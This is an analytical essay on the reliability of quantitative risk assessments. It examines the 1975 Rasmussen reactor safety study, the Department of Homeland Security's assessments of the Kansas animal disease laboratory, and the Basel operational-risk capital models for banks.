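On these figures, only about one melt in 150 would kill ten or more people. The worst accident in the calculation would kill 3,300 people and had a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. The team said its probabilities could be off by a factor of 5 in either direction and its death counts by a factor of 4.

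The executive summary compared the curve with other risks. It estimated that 100 reactors were as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill 1,000 people in a US town. By its estimates, fires, air crashes, dam failures and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than the reactors to kill large numbers of people. Someone living near a reactor had an estimated 1 in 5 billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

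These comparisons counted only deaths within about a year of the accident. The reason given in a footnote was that comparable long-term figures did not exist for other disasters, but leaving out later deaths made reactors look safer. According to the main report, an accident at the one-in-a-million level for 100 reactors would also cause about 860 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades. If that rate lasted 30 years, about 26,000 people would die of cancer, far more than the 1,000 deaths in the meteor comparison.

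The study's history both supports and weakens the charge that its inputs were chosen to suit its sponsor, the AEC. In 1973, before doing much work on fault trees, Rasmussen gave the AEC's commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for a melt with serious health consequences, and they let the full study go ahead. The 1974 draft put the overall chance of a melt at 1 in 17,000, which, Wellock writes, "broke the spell" of the earlier figure. The AEC had a strong interest in a low number, but the method it paid for produced a much higher one. The AEC had more influence on the presentation. A pro-nuclear commissioner had asked for the section comparing reactors with everyday risks, and this section became the executive summary.

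### What the reviewers could and could not judge

Supporters of nuclear power used the study in Congress to defend a law that limited the industry's liability for accidents. Morris Udall, a congressman who chaired a committee overseeing the industry, asked for a review, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis. After a year's work, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that event trees and fault trees were sound in principle and that the study was the best available account of reactor accidents. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it "greatly understated" the error bounds.

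Reviewers could not tell whether the study's risk estimate was too high or too low, because they had found large errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, as staff at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did in 1975 after a fire knocked out safety equipment. This omission pushed its estimate up. The study may also have overlooked important accidents or underrated failures with a shared cause, which would have pushed it down.

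Some of the data were very sparse. In places the team derived a whole distribution from a few observations, and it studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Lewis and colleagues were concerned about guesses at events nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel. They did not object to expert judgement as such, and pointed out that racetrack odds are subjective yet match the results remarkably well over time, because the people who set them have seen many races.

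The sharpest criticism concerned common-cause failures, in which one defect or event disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up. A reactor shuts down when control rods slide into the core, and the team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to do so. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion. If instead one rod's failure means that all of them fail 1% of the time, the probability is one in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

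√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about one in two million, 500 times higher. Nothing about control rods makes one kind of average more appropriate than the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They added that the lower bound was absurd, since rods of the same design in the same reactor must share some causes of failure.

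The error affected the larger calculation less than this suggests. The NRC's staff knew of one shutdown system, in a German reactor, that had failed when its operators tested it. One such failure in 659 reactor-years implied a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that a shutdown would fail when needed, four to five times the study's estimate. That is much less than a factor of 500, but the error in this one system is nearly as large as the study's whole allowance for error. The reviewers thought analysts should give only upper and lower bounds in such cases.

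One of the seven, the physicist Frank von Hippel, had a more basic doubt about whether any calculation for such a complex machine could justify great confidence in a meltdown rate well below the limit set by operating experience. By 1978 US reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, which was enough to show that meltdowns were not common, but not that they were as rare as 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

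### Withdrawing the total and keeping the ranking

On 18 January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting the review. The NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded as reliable the study's estimate of the overall risk, which it had called realistic, objective and meaningful in 1975. It also required its staff to mention the wide uncertainty whenever they compared reactors with other dangers.

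The NRC still told its staff to make more use of risk assessment. They could use the study's figures to compare designs or safety requirements, as long as they took the criticisms into account. They could also estimate which accidents mattered most if they had enough data for a fair comparison. But they could estimate the absolute probability that a system would fail only if they had adequate data and either stated the uncertainty or made the analysis deliberately cautious.

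This distinction between relative and absolute risk is sound, because an error shared by every estimate leaves their order unchanged, as with Stark's building owner. But many errors affect only one accident. A 500-fold mistake about control rods would change where failed shutdowns rank, and an accident missing from the event trees would not be ranked. A ranking is therefore more reliable than a total only when the items on it share most of their errors.

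The two sides drew opposite lessons in a television discussion that month, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. Udall said that Rasmussen had tried "to quantify things that aren't quantifiable". Henry Kendall, a physicist who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the industry had badly needed a report that reactors were safe and had got one, although he did not accuse its authors of dishonesty. John Taylor of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, replied that plants were safe because of cautious standards and several layers of backup, which predated the study. He noted that the industry had not relaxed those standards, though it could have if it had taken the study's numbers literally.

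The industry's most specific reply came from EPRI, the electricity companies' research institute. EPRI agreed with the reviewers on most points but argued that the study was probably too pessimistic. It estimated that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too narrow, and it said that the study could be too optimistic by a factor of 4 at most. Applied to the headline figure of 1 in 20,000, these factors give a best estimate of 1 in 240,000 and a ceiling of about 1 in 5,000, which is 48 times the best estimate.

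The industry's reply therefore supported Lewis on the error bars. The study's upper limit was 25 times its lower one. If "13 times too narrow" refers to that ratio, the upper limit should have been about 325 times the lower one. The claim that the mean was too high deserves more caution, because EPRI's report came from Science Applications, a contractor that had helped quantify the fault trees and event trees in the original study.

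### Predictions and the record since

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By then, US power reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a melt by that date was about 2%, so the study looked far too optimistic at the time.

Since then no other US power reactor has had a core melt, and total operating experience has grown to roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt over that total is 22%, so the estimate no longer looks bad. EPRI's best estimate of 1 in 240,000 looks worse, because it implies a chance of only 2%. The old figure of one in a million implies 0.5%.

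One event cannot narrow the range much further. If core melts happened once in 1,000 reactor-years, there would be a 4% chance of seeing no more than one in 5,000 reactor-years. If they happened once in 100,000, there would be a 5% chance of seeing any. Any rate between these two, which differ by a factor of 100, fits the US record reasonably well. Operators and regulators also altered the plants after each accident, so the true rate has changed and the record averages over reactors of different quality.

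In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. The reactors were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types that Rasmussen's team had analysed, though the team had considered only US sites. Worldwide, reactors of these two types have run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, that would produce 0.75 melts on average. The record contains four, counting Three Mile Island. If all four were independent, the probability of at least that many would be 0.7%, which would cast serious doubt on the study's estimate. But the same tsunami caused three of them, so the record contains only two separate accidents, and the probability of two or more is 17%, which is unremarkable. Whether the record contradicts the estimate therefore depends on whether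 one counts reactors or accidents. The two counts differ because of common-cause failure, the subject of Lewis's harshest criticism. Neither count includes the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, because that reactor had a very different design.

The two accidents are better evidence about the study's ranking of dangers than about its estimate of total risk. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues criticized the NRC for not adjusting its priorities to match. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and the operators then cut back the emergency cooling. Because the team had published its ranking before the accident and against the prevailing view, the accident does validate the ranking, though only to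 a limited extent.

The study team expected earthquakes, floods and tidal waves to add little to the risk of a meltdown. The Fukushima accident, in which a tsunami led to meltdowns, is evidence against that ranking. Lewis and colleagues were unconvinced by the study's treatment of earthquakes and fires, but they had no better estimate.

Parts of such a model are easier to test than the whole. Rasmussen's team found enough operating records to check its predictions for two safety systems, and both predictions were within about a factor of 2 of the observed values. The general manager of a British reliability service reported that the observed failure rates for about 50 pieces of equipment were within a factor of 4 of the predictions. These checks support the fault trees for ordinary equipment but do not test whether the trees include every important accident. Including every important accident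 matters just as much when validating AI risk models.

No operating record can test the curve's estimates for the deadliest accidents. Even if an accident with 1,000 early deaths were 100 times likelier than the study calculated for 100 reactors, there would still be a 99.5% chance of fifty years passing without one. Of all the study's results, experience could do least to confirm or refute the most famous one, the comparison with meteors.

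### How the NRC uses these models now

The NRC says risk assessment now plays "a major role" in the regulation of US reactors. It combines the results with engineers' qualitative judgement and calls the combination "risk-informed". In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, for example, Wood, Kuritzky and colleagues (2025) present a draft assessment of a plant with two reactors. They estimate a core-damage rate of 1 in 77,000 per year for accidents that start inside the plant or with a loss of grid power while a reactor is shut down, for example for refuelling. This estimate covers only part of the plant's risk, so it is not comparable with the 1975 figure of 1 in 20,000.

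Most of this risk comes from losing the grid supply. US plants have since acquired portable pumps and generators, and including these in the model cuts the rate by about half, to 1 in 160,000. The size of that reduction depends on the analysts' judgement that the portable equipment would fail 30% of the time, and that a pump operators might then keep running without power would fail at the same rate. Wood and colleagues used sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output depends on each input, to test these figures. If both failure rates are 50%, the equipment reduces the risk by 37% instead of 49%, and if both are zero, it reduces the risk by 66%. Nobody can verify the 30% figure, but the equipment is worth having at any of these values.

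The upper end of the later assessment's 90% range is about 12 times the lower end, compared with 25 times in 1975. The narrower range is not evidence that analysts now know twice as much, because it covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model itself. According to the assessment, the range offers only limited insight. The assessment also estimates that someone living near the plant has a 1 in 700 billion chance per year of dying soon after an accident of this kind. Ord and colleagues' argument implies that the possibility of a mistake in the analysis must outweigh a number that small. The NRC can still use the estimate to judge whether the risk is below its safety goal, because the estimate is far enough below the goal to allow for a considerable error. However, the NRC will not base any decision about the plant solely on the assessment.

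## The risk assessments of a Kansas animal disease laboratory, 2010–2012

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to replace an old animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, with the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility on the mainland, in Manhattan, Kansas. Scientists at the new laboratory would study diseases such as foot-and-mouth, which spreads very easily among cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. In 2009 Congress barred DHS from spending construction money until it had assessed the risk at the Kansas site and the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, had reviewed the assessment.

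The site is in a corner of the Kansas State University campus, near a veterinary college full of susceptible animals and a football stadium that holds 52,200 people. About 9.5% of US cattle live within 200 miles, according to the National Research Council's *Consideration of Site-Specific Risk and Mitigation Factors*. In an earlier study, DHS had compared possible sites by giving each a label for overall risk. The label was "moderate" for every mainland site and "low" for Plum Island, according to GAO's *Biological Research*, a 2009 report by Congress's auditors.

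### Two estimates a thousandfold apart

DHS finished its first assessment of the Kansas site in June 2010. The following month it wrote that the laboratory would bring "extremely low risk" compared with the greater risk of the virus arriving from elsewhere. DHS had not estimated that other risk, so the comparison had no basis. It had estimated how likely the virus was to escape by various routes but had not combined those estimates over the life of the building. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) did so and found that DHS's figures implied a nearly 70% chance that a release would cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years, at a cost of $9bn to $50bn.

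The reviewers did not endorse the 70% estimate and thought the true risk could well be higher, because DHS had left out the animals at the veterinary college and the cleaning of animal pens, which sprays virus into the air.

Congress then ordered a revision. In February 2012 DHS produced a new assessment covering 142 events that could release the virus, including tornadoes and earthquakes. It put the total chance of a release at 0.11% over 50 years, or about 1 in 46,000 a year.

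To compare the two figures, suppose that the yearly chance q stays constant. The chance of at least one release in 50 years is then 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives

q = 1 − 0.30^(1/50) = 2.4%, or about 1 in 42.

| | 2010 assessment | 2012 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance over 50 years | nearly 70% | 0.11% |
| Chance per year | 1 in 42 | 1 in 46,000 |
| Expected loss per year, if an outbreak costs $9bn to $50bn | $210m to $1.2bn | $0.2m to $1.1m |
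| Likeliest cause | human error | earthquakes and tornadoes |

The yearly release rates in the two assessments differ by a factor of about 1,100. Dividing 70% by 0.11% gives about 640, which understates the change because a probability cannot exceed 100%, however frequent releases are. The assessments also differ in scope, since the 70% came from two routes, contaminated objects and workers without masks, while the 0.11% covers all 142 events.

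A difference this large would reverse many decisions. For example, a safeguard that cost $10m a year and halved the risk would be well worth the money on the 2010 figures but not on the 2012 ones.

### Where the reduction came from

When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released the new figure in March 2012, Kansas Public Radio reported that the laboratory's supporters attributed it to changes in the design. The 2010 assessment had used plans that were 15% complete, while those available in 2012 were 65% complete. DHS said the new design had full backups for the systems that treat exhaust air and waste, and that its containment areas met a tornado standard similar to the nuclear industry's.

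These improvements were real. In 2010 the reviewers had worried that DHS was leaving out backup air filters to save money. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* explains that a second committee, which was not asked to judge the building's safety, found that the new plans dealt with the earlier concerns. The committee accepted that better design might explain some of the reduction. But in the 2010 assessment the virus mostly escaped with people and their belongings, which stronger walls would not prevent.

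Between the 2010 and 2012 assessments, DHS's estimate of the risk from worker mistakes and ordinary equipment breakdowns fell by a factor of more than 20,000. In 2010, two such routes alone had accounted for a risk of 1 in 42 per year. In the 2012 assessment, natural hazards were about 20 times more likely to release the virus than all such mistakes and breakdowns combined, which therefore made up about one twenty-first of the total risk, or roughly 1 in a million per year.

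Part of this came from a new rule that anyone handling infected animals would always wear an N95 mask, which filters the air the wearer breathes. Workers without masks had accounted for about half of the 70%, and the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Accident Event Modeling* (2012) suggests that this was why DHS introduced the rule. DHS's analysts assumed that the masks would fail 2.5% of the time. One study they cited, of workers in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, had found a failure rate of around 75%. Another had found a rate of about 25% when masks fitted badly, which the analysts divided by ten, reasoning that the laboratory would require masks to fit.

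The reviewers doubted that masks were needed. Other foot-and-mouth laboratories do not require them. In experiments published between 2003 and 2010, showering and changing clothes were enough to stop workers from carrying a couple of strains from one animal room to another. DHS's analysts knew of some of these experiments but calculated the risk from data published in 1969 and 1970. If the newer results hold for other strains, the 2010 assessment may have overstated the risk of workers carrying the virus, so its 70% figure is also doubtful.

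The analysts also assumed very low rates of human error. For at least one route, they assumed that the laboratory's workers would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities. The reviewers found little justification for these rates and no sign that they came from published research or experience.

The estimate was also low because of how much virus DHS's analysts assumed was available to escape. For spills and similar accidents, they assumed 36,000 infectious units per millilitre. The National Research Council called this too low by at least a factor of 100 for the most common daily procedure, growing virus in cell cultures. The committee's own typical range, 100,000 to 10 million units, lies entirely above DHS's figure, but it is between 3 and 280 times as high, so "at least" is an overstatement. The analysts based their choice of cell culture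 on a 1966 paper, although laboratories have since adopted others. For virus in the air, they used two studies and left out at least four that had found much higher concentrations.

The assessment then combined many probabilities as if all failures were independent, the mistake that Lewis's group had criticised in the reactor study's control-rod calculation. Suppose a worker fits a mask badly on one day in 100 and skips the shower on one day in 100. If the two lapses are independent, they coincide on one day in 10,000. If the worker tends to do both when in a hurry, and so skips the shower on half of the days with a badly fitted mask, they coincide on one day in 200, 50 times as often.

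The averaging was also faulty. For each uncertain quantity, the analysts ran the model with a low, a middle and a high value, then gave the middle result a weight of 90% and the others 5% each. The reviewers called this "purely ad hoc". In the earlier example of stolen customer records, where the loss has a median of $10m and a 90% interval of $1m to $100m, these weights would give an average loss of $14m, about half the correct $27m. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation over the whole distribution would have avoided the error.

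Mistakes like these compound because the model multiplies its inputs. If three inputs are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is nearly the whole difference between the two assessments. The reviewers could not tell how much each cause had contributed to that difference. A thorough sensitivity analysis would have helped, but DHS had not done one. Its only measure of uncertainty covered random variation and ignored the analysts' lack of knowledge about the inputs. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) concluded that this created "a false sense of precision".

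The reviewers also thought that such low risks were out of line with experience of most complex industrial systems. They noted that too few comparable laboratories exist to validate the estimate, but a rough check against past escapes is possible. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England and infected nearby farms. If 50 laboratories had each run for 50 years with a yearly risk of 1 in 46,000, the chance of at least one such escape would have been about 5%. One escape from an older site cannot establish the risk in Kansas, but it suggests that a yearly risk of 1 in 46,000 would be exceptionally low.

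### Earthquakes ahead of human error

In 2010 DHS and its reviewers agreed that human error was the most likely cause of a release. The 2012 assessment ranked earthquakes first, although eastern Kansas has few of them and lies in Tornado Alley. The second committee questioned this ranking and traced it to errors that overstated the risk from earthquakes, whereas the errors about workers had understated the risk from human error.

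Low buildings are most vulnerable to rapid shaking, but DHS's analysts used the probability of slower shaking, which was perhaps 20 times higher. Simply dividing by 20 would overcorrect, because the rarer, rapid shaking also does more damage. The analysts also underestimated the building's strength, and the committee thought this might have inflated the probability of a release by several orders of magnitude. For tornadoes, the analysts assumed that winds of 260 to 280 mph would release all the available virus, without analysing how the building would fail.

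If the estimate for natural hazards was 20 times too high, correcting it would remove its entire lead over human error and equipment failure. Any increase in the assumed rate of human error would then put daily operations first. The ranking was therefore even less reliable than the total, because overestimating the risk from earthquakes and underestimating the risk from workers partly offset each other in the total but distort the ranking in the same direction. Anyone who set priorities by the ranking might have spent money on stronger walls when spending it on training would have done more good.

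### Evidence of motivated inputs

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had a reason to want a low risk estimate, as a bank does when its own model determines how much capital it must hold. According to DHS, Congress required the new assessment to show how calculated risks had been "significantly reduced", so the analysts knew before they began that the estimate was supposed to fall.

Many of the analysts' choices lowered the estimated risk. The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* (2012) states that they described optimistic values as conservative and at times used the lowest available input when other data would have given a higher risk. If the wish for approval influenced these choices, even unconsciously, the inputs were motivated.

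Unsupported inputs favoured approval in a public document with billions of dollars at stake, but the record does not show whether anyone chose them for that reason. The reviewers blamed questionable inputs on too little familiarity with the scientific literature and with how such laboratories work. The danger from earthquakes and tornadoes was also exaggerated, which someone trying to produce the lowest possible number would be unlikely to do, although the exaggeration did the project little harm while the total stayed at 1 in 46,000.

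The case also supports the defenders' claim that outsiders can challenge written numbers. The second committee examined only a sample of the event trees in detail, yet it found the misread mask study and the cell-culture paper from 1966. If DHS had only rated the risk "low", the committee would have had no mask failure rate to check. The first committee needed only to add up DHS's own estimates to refute the words "extremely low risk".

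The 2012 assessment gave numbers for its hundreds of inputs, but with appendices it ran to more than 1,300 pages, and the committee did not have time to review all the inputs. It often could not verify results because DHS had presented the methods or data poorly. Producing this criticism also required a panel of experts and an order from Congress, and it was published three months after news reports that the risk had fallen from 70% to 0.1%.

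### The decision to build

The second committee concluded in June 2012 that the assessment was "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risks. On the same day, Kansas's governor and two senators issued a joint statement supporting the project, according to Agri-Pulse's *Kansas lawmakers urge construction of bio defense facility* (2012). Congress had made construction money depend on the review being completed, not on its verdict, so the criticism did not block the laboratory.

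The Department of Homeland Security stressed on its website that the reviewers had found the design sound and the new assessment much better than the old one. It described their objections as questions about assumptions that it would address in later work, and did not mention their overall conclusion. It also asked the National Research Council to study whether the country needed such a laboratory, but ruled out reconsidering the site.

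Work on the laboratory's power and utility plant began in 2013, and the laboratory formally opened in 2023. There was a case for building it even if the risk was substantial, and both committees agreed that the country needed this kind of research. But the expected loss was at least $210m a year on the 2010 figures. Officials who approved the project on economic grounds therefore had to believe either that its benefits were worth more than that or that the risk was well below 1 in 42, though not necessarily as low as 1 in 46,000.

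## Banks' simulated loss models for capital, and their withdrawal

International rules let large banks use their own simulations to decide how much capital to hold against fraud, mistakes and system failures. Capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and banks generally regard it as more expensive than borrowing, so they, like the Department of Homeland Security, had a reason to want low risk estimates.

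The 2004 Basel II agreement, issued by the Basel Committee, a group of national bank regulators, required banks to hold capital for operational risk. Regulators had begun to take this risk seriously after a trader's hidden bets bankrupted Barings, a British bank, in 1995. A bank could hold 15% of its gross income, or between 12% and 18% of the income of each business line. If its regulator agreed, it could use the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA) and calculate the amount with its own model.

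### How a bank calculated its capital

Basel II required a result comparable to the 99.9th percentile of losses over one year, but did not prescribe a model for calculating it. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) quotes this standard. In other words, a bank needed enough capital to cover its losses in all but one year in 1,000.

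*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the most widely used method. A bank sorted its risks into categories, using a standard grid of eight business lines and seven types of event. For each category, it estimated a distribution for the number of losses in a year and another for the size of each loss. Banks usually modeled the number of losses with a Poisson distribution, which assumes that losses arrive independently at a constant average rate. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined these distributions into a loss exceedance curve for the bank's total yearly losses, and the 99.9th percentile was one point on that curve.

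Banks had to use four kinds of information. The first was their own loss records, and the second was records of other banks' losses, which they could buy. For the third, managers and specialists wrote scenarios of severe losses and estimated how likely they were. The fourth covered the state of the business and its controls, such as how often key controls failed their tests.

Peters and colleagues simulate a bank that has ten losses a year on average. Loss sizes are lognormal, with a median of about €163,000 (the natural logarithm of the loss has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2.5). The bank loses about €37m in an average year, but the 99.9th percentile of its annual loss is €1.87bn, fifty times as much.

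A shortcut shows where that figure comes from. The bank has about 10,000 losses in 1,000 years, and in the worst year nearly all the damage comes from a single loss. The model therefore has to estimate the loss that only one in 10,000 exceeds, which lies 3.72 standard deviations up the bell curve:

capital ≈ exp(12 + 2.5 × 3.72) + €37m ≈ €1.8bn.

After ten years this bank would have about 100 losses on record, and the largest would typically be around €77m. Its capital depends on a loss more than twenty times larger than any it has recorded. A hundred losses would also leave the standard deviation uncertain by about 0.3 either way. The formula gives capital of €0.6bn at a standard deviation of 2.2 and €5.5bn at 2.8, even if the lognormal is exactly the right shape.

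Actual banks record far more than ten losses a year, but most are too small to help much in estimating the tail. The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers 10.6 million losses from 119 banks. The 20 largest losses made up 29.5% of the total amount.

### A threshold that experience cannot test

If a bank has set its threshold correctly, the chance that its annual losses stay below that threshold for 100 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A century without a breach is therefore likely, but it would also be likely with many thresholds that are too low.

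| True yearly chance of exceeding the threshold | Chance of no breach in 10 years | Chance of no breach in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (correct) | 99% | 90% |
| 1 in 200 | 95% | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% |

Few banks had even ten years of good records. In records that short, a loss threshold that a bank would actually exceed once a century looks almost the same as a correct one.

Regulators could learn more by pooling banks' records. If 42 banks all had correct thresholds and ten years of records, there would be a 34% chance of at least one breach. If every threshold were really a once-a-century loss, the chance would be over 98%. A pooled record could therefore expose a tenfold error across the industry, provided the banks' losses were independent. They were not entirely independent, because many banks paid penalties for similar misconduct after the 2008 financial crisis. Several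 breaches could share one cause, as the three meltdowns at Fukushima did. A pooled test also would not show which bank's model was wrong.

People who built such models acknowledged the problem early. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the available data and found many of the difficulties "insurmountable". Three of them later defended internal models in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016), but conceded that banks could not estimate a once-in-1,000-years loss with any precision.

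### Estimates that depended on the modeller

Since events could not test the figure, it matters how far it moved when competent analysts made different choices. de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, analysed one year of losses from six large international banks. They simulated a million years with a power-law (Pareto) tail and a million with a lognormal tail. Applied to a bank with $100bn of assets, their median results are:

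| Assumed tail | Exceeded one year in 20 | Exceeded one year in 100 | Exceeded one year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | $66m | $117m | $468m |
| Lognormal | $47m | $56m | $70m |

The two tails differ by 40% at the one-in-20 level, which a bank could check within a few decades. At the level that set capital, they differ almost sevenfold, and statistical tests on the banks' data did little to show which tail was right. The figures also depended on the assumption about frequency. When the model predicted each bank's number of losses from its size and let that number vary more from year to year, the lognormal figure rose to $273m and the power-law figure fell to $400m.

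De Fontnouvelle and colleagues thought the original lognormal result was too small. Their benchmark was about 0.6% of assets, which they derived from the capital banks already reported and from what the Basel Committee considered reasonable. Because this benchmark was not a record of losses, matching it does not validate a model and shows only that its answer is conventional. They also had only a year of data, and they counted results within a factor of ten as consistent. That tolerance may be fair for a new field, but a bank with a tenth of the capital it needs could fail.

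Dutta and Perry, also at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the common techniques with new ones of their own in *A Tale of Tails* and found that the new ones performed better. According to Risk.net's *Boston Fed assess op risk models*, they also found that different models of the same institution could give "materially different capital estimates", and that extreme value theory, the branch of statistics de Fontnouvelle and colleagues had used for their power-law tails, might not suit operational risk.

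Banks' practice varied as much as the research. In 2008 the Basel Committee surveyed 42 banks that used the AMA or were serious candidates for it. One bank put all its losses in a single category and two used more than 3,000. The Committee suspected that the number depended as much on "modeller's preferences" as on real differences between banks. It warned that using few categories tends to lower capital, because the model then treats most losses as independent. Banks that estimated how losses in different categories move together most often relied on expert judgement. Many then combined the categories with a Gaussian copula, a formula that may understate the chance of several extreme losses in the same year.

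### Scenarios and the incentive to hold less capital

Banks filled the gap in their records with scenarios. The Basel Committee found that many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios of losses above €10m as actual losses of that size. It also found that scenarios and records implied broadly similar frequencies of large losses at AMA banks. This is some support for the experts who wrote the scenarios, although they presumably already knew their own bank's history.

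The scenarios look less reliable for rarer losses. At the typical bank, they implied a loss above €88m once in 100 years and one above €194m once in 1,000 years, a ratio of only 2.2. The power-law tails that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues estimated imply a ratio of three to seven. The comparison is rough, because it involves different banks and the true shape of the tail is in dispute, but it suggests that experts may have underestimated how much larger the worst losses are than merely bad ones.

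The Basel Committee reported that banks lacked consistent controls against bias in their scenarios, though it did not measure the bias itself. Basel II required banks to compare scenarios with actual losses, yet only 26 of the 42 banks said they checked their scenarios against other data. Nearly all had a risk control department review the scenarios, but at some banks the same department also helped produce them.

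It is harder to establish whether banks skewed their models to reduce capital. The Basel Committee found that the typical AMA bank held capital equal to 10.8% of gross income, compared with 12.8% at other banks and 15% under the simplest formula. Yet AMA banks had more frequent and more severe large losses relative to their size. For each loss of €100,000 or more in a year, they held €16.9m of capital, while other banks held €28.9m.

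This pattern would appear whether or not banks chose inputs to lower their capital. A bank that could choose its method would be more likely to build a model if it expected the result to be below the standard charge, so even unbiased models would give low figures on average. The Committee added that AMA banks were larger and better at recording losses, which would make their losses look more frequent. The figures therefore show that banks with models held less capital, but not that any bank chose a distribution to achieve this. A regulator would have had trouble proving that motive, because a bank could defend either tail in the table above, even though choosing the thinner one would save it hundreds of millions of dollars.

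### The formula that replaced the models

The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2011) guidelines still expected banks' practices to "converge towards a narrower band". But its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish the AMA, because the models were inherently complex and banks' practices differed too much for anyone to compare the results. Capital requirements had become more variable, which had eroded confidence in banks' published capital ratios. Schwartz (2016), in *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management*, reports that the proposal also blamed the existing rules for "insufficient levels of capital for some banks".

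The simple income-based formulas had also done badly. Peters and colleagues quote the Committee's finding that operational losses grew more frequent and severe during and after the financial crisis, while the capital these formulas required stayed level or fell. The Committee therefore proposed to replace the formulas along with the AMA.

The new formula starts with a measure of the bank's size, built from its income and some of its expenses. A percentage of this measure, which rises with size, gives a base amount B. The bank then calculates a loss component L from its last ten years of losses. In the 2016 proposal, L was seven times average yearly losses, plus seven times the part due to losses above €10m and five times the part due to losses above €100m. For all but the smallest banks,

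capital = €110m + (B − €110m) × ln(e − 1 + L/B).

A bank with a size measure of €8bn has a B of €1.36bn. If it loses €194m a year, all in losses below €10m, L equals B and the bank must hold €1.36bn in capital. If its losses double, it must hold €1.75bn, 29% more. If it has no losses, it must still hold €0.79bn.

The Committee confirmed the withdrawal in December 2017. The final formula uses 15 times a bank's average yearly losses, with no extra weight for large losses. National regulators may leave a bank's loss history out of the calculation, in which case capital depends only on the bank's size.

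### What the models' defenders wanted to keep

Mignola and colleagues, who worked in the risk departments of two large banks, objected that the 2016 formula hardly responds to risk. They compared banks with the same average losses, some with many small losses and others with a few huge ones. The 99.9th percentile was about 33 times higher for the riskiest bank than for the safest, but the formula would require at most 50% more capital. In one example, the formula requires €980m from each of two banks of the same size, although the 99.9th percentile is €116m for one and €2.06bn for the other. They warned that many of their riskiest profiles may not match any actual bank.

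These comparisons favor the models, because Mignola and colleagues simulated the losses and so knew the true percentile. They also fitted models to ten years of simulated losses and found that the results varied less than the formula's, but those models assumed a lognormal distribution, the same kind that had generated the losses. A real bank does not know the shape of its loss distribution, and de Fontnouvelle and colleagues had shown that the shape alone could change the result almost sevenfold. So although the formula does not capture real differences in risk, the models could produce differences that came only from the analyst's choice of distribution.

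Peters and colleagues found that the proposed formula was unstable too. In their simulations, a single large loss entering the ten-year record could more than double a bank's required capital from one year to the next, even though its risk stayed the same. They also argued that the formula discards three of the four kinds of information that Basel II had required, and that it rewards banks for failing to report losses. Banks can therefore manipulate the new system as well, though hiding a loss is more clearly wrong than choosing one distribution over another. More broadly, the defenders argued, as in the Kansas case, that outsiders could at least criticise a statistical model scientifically.

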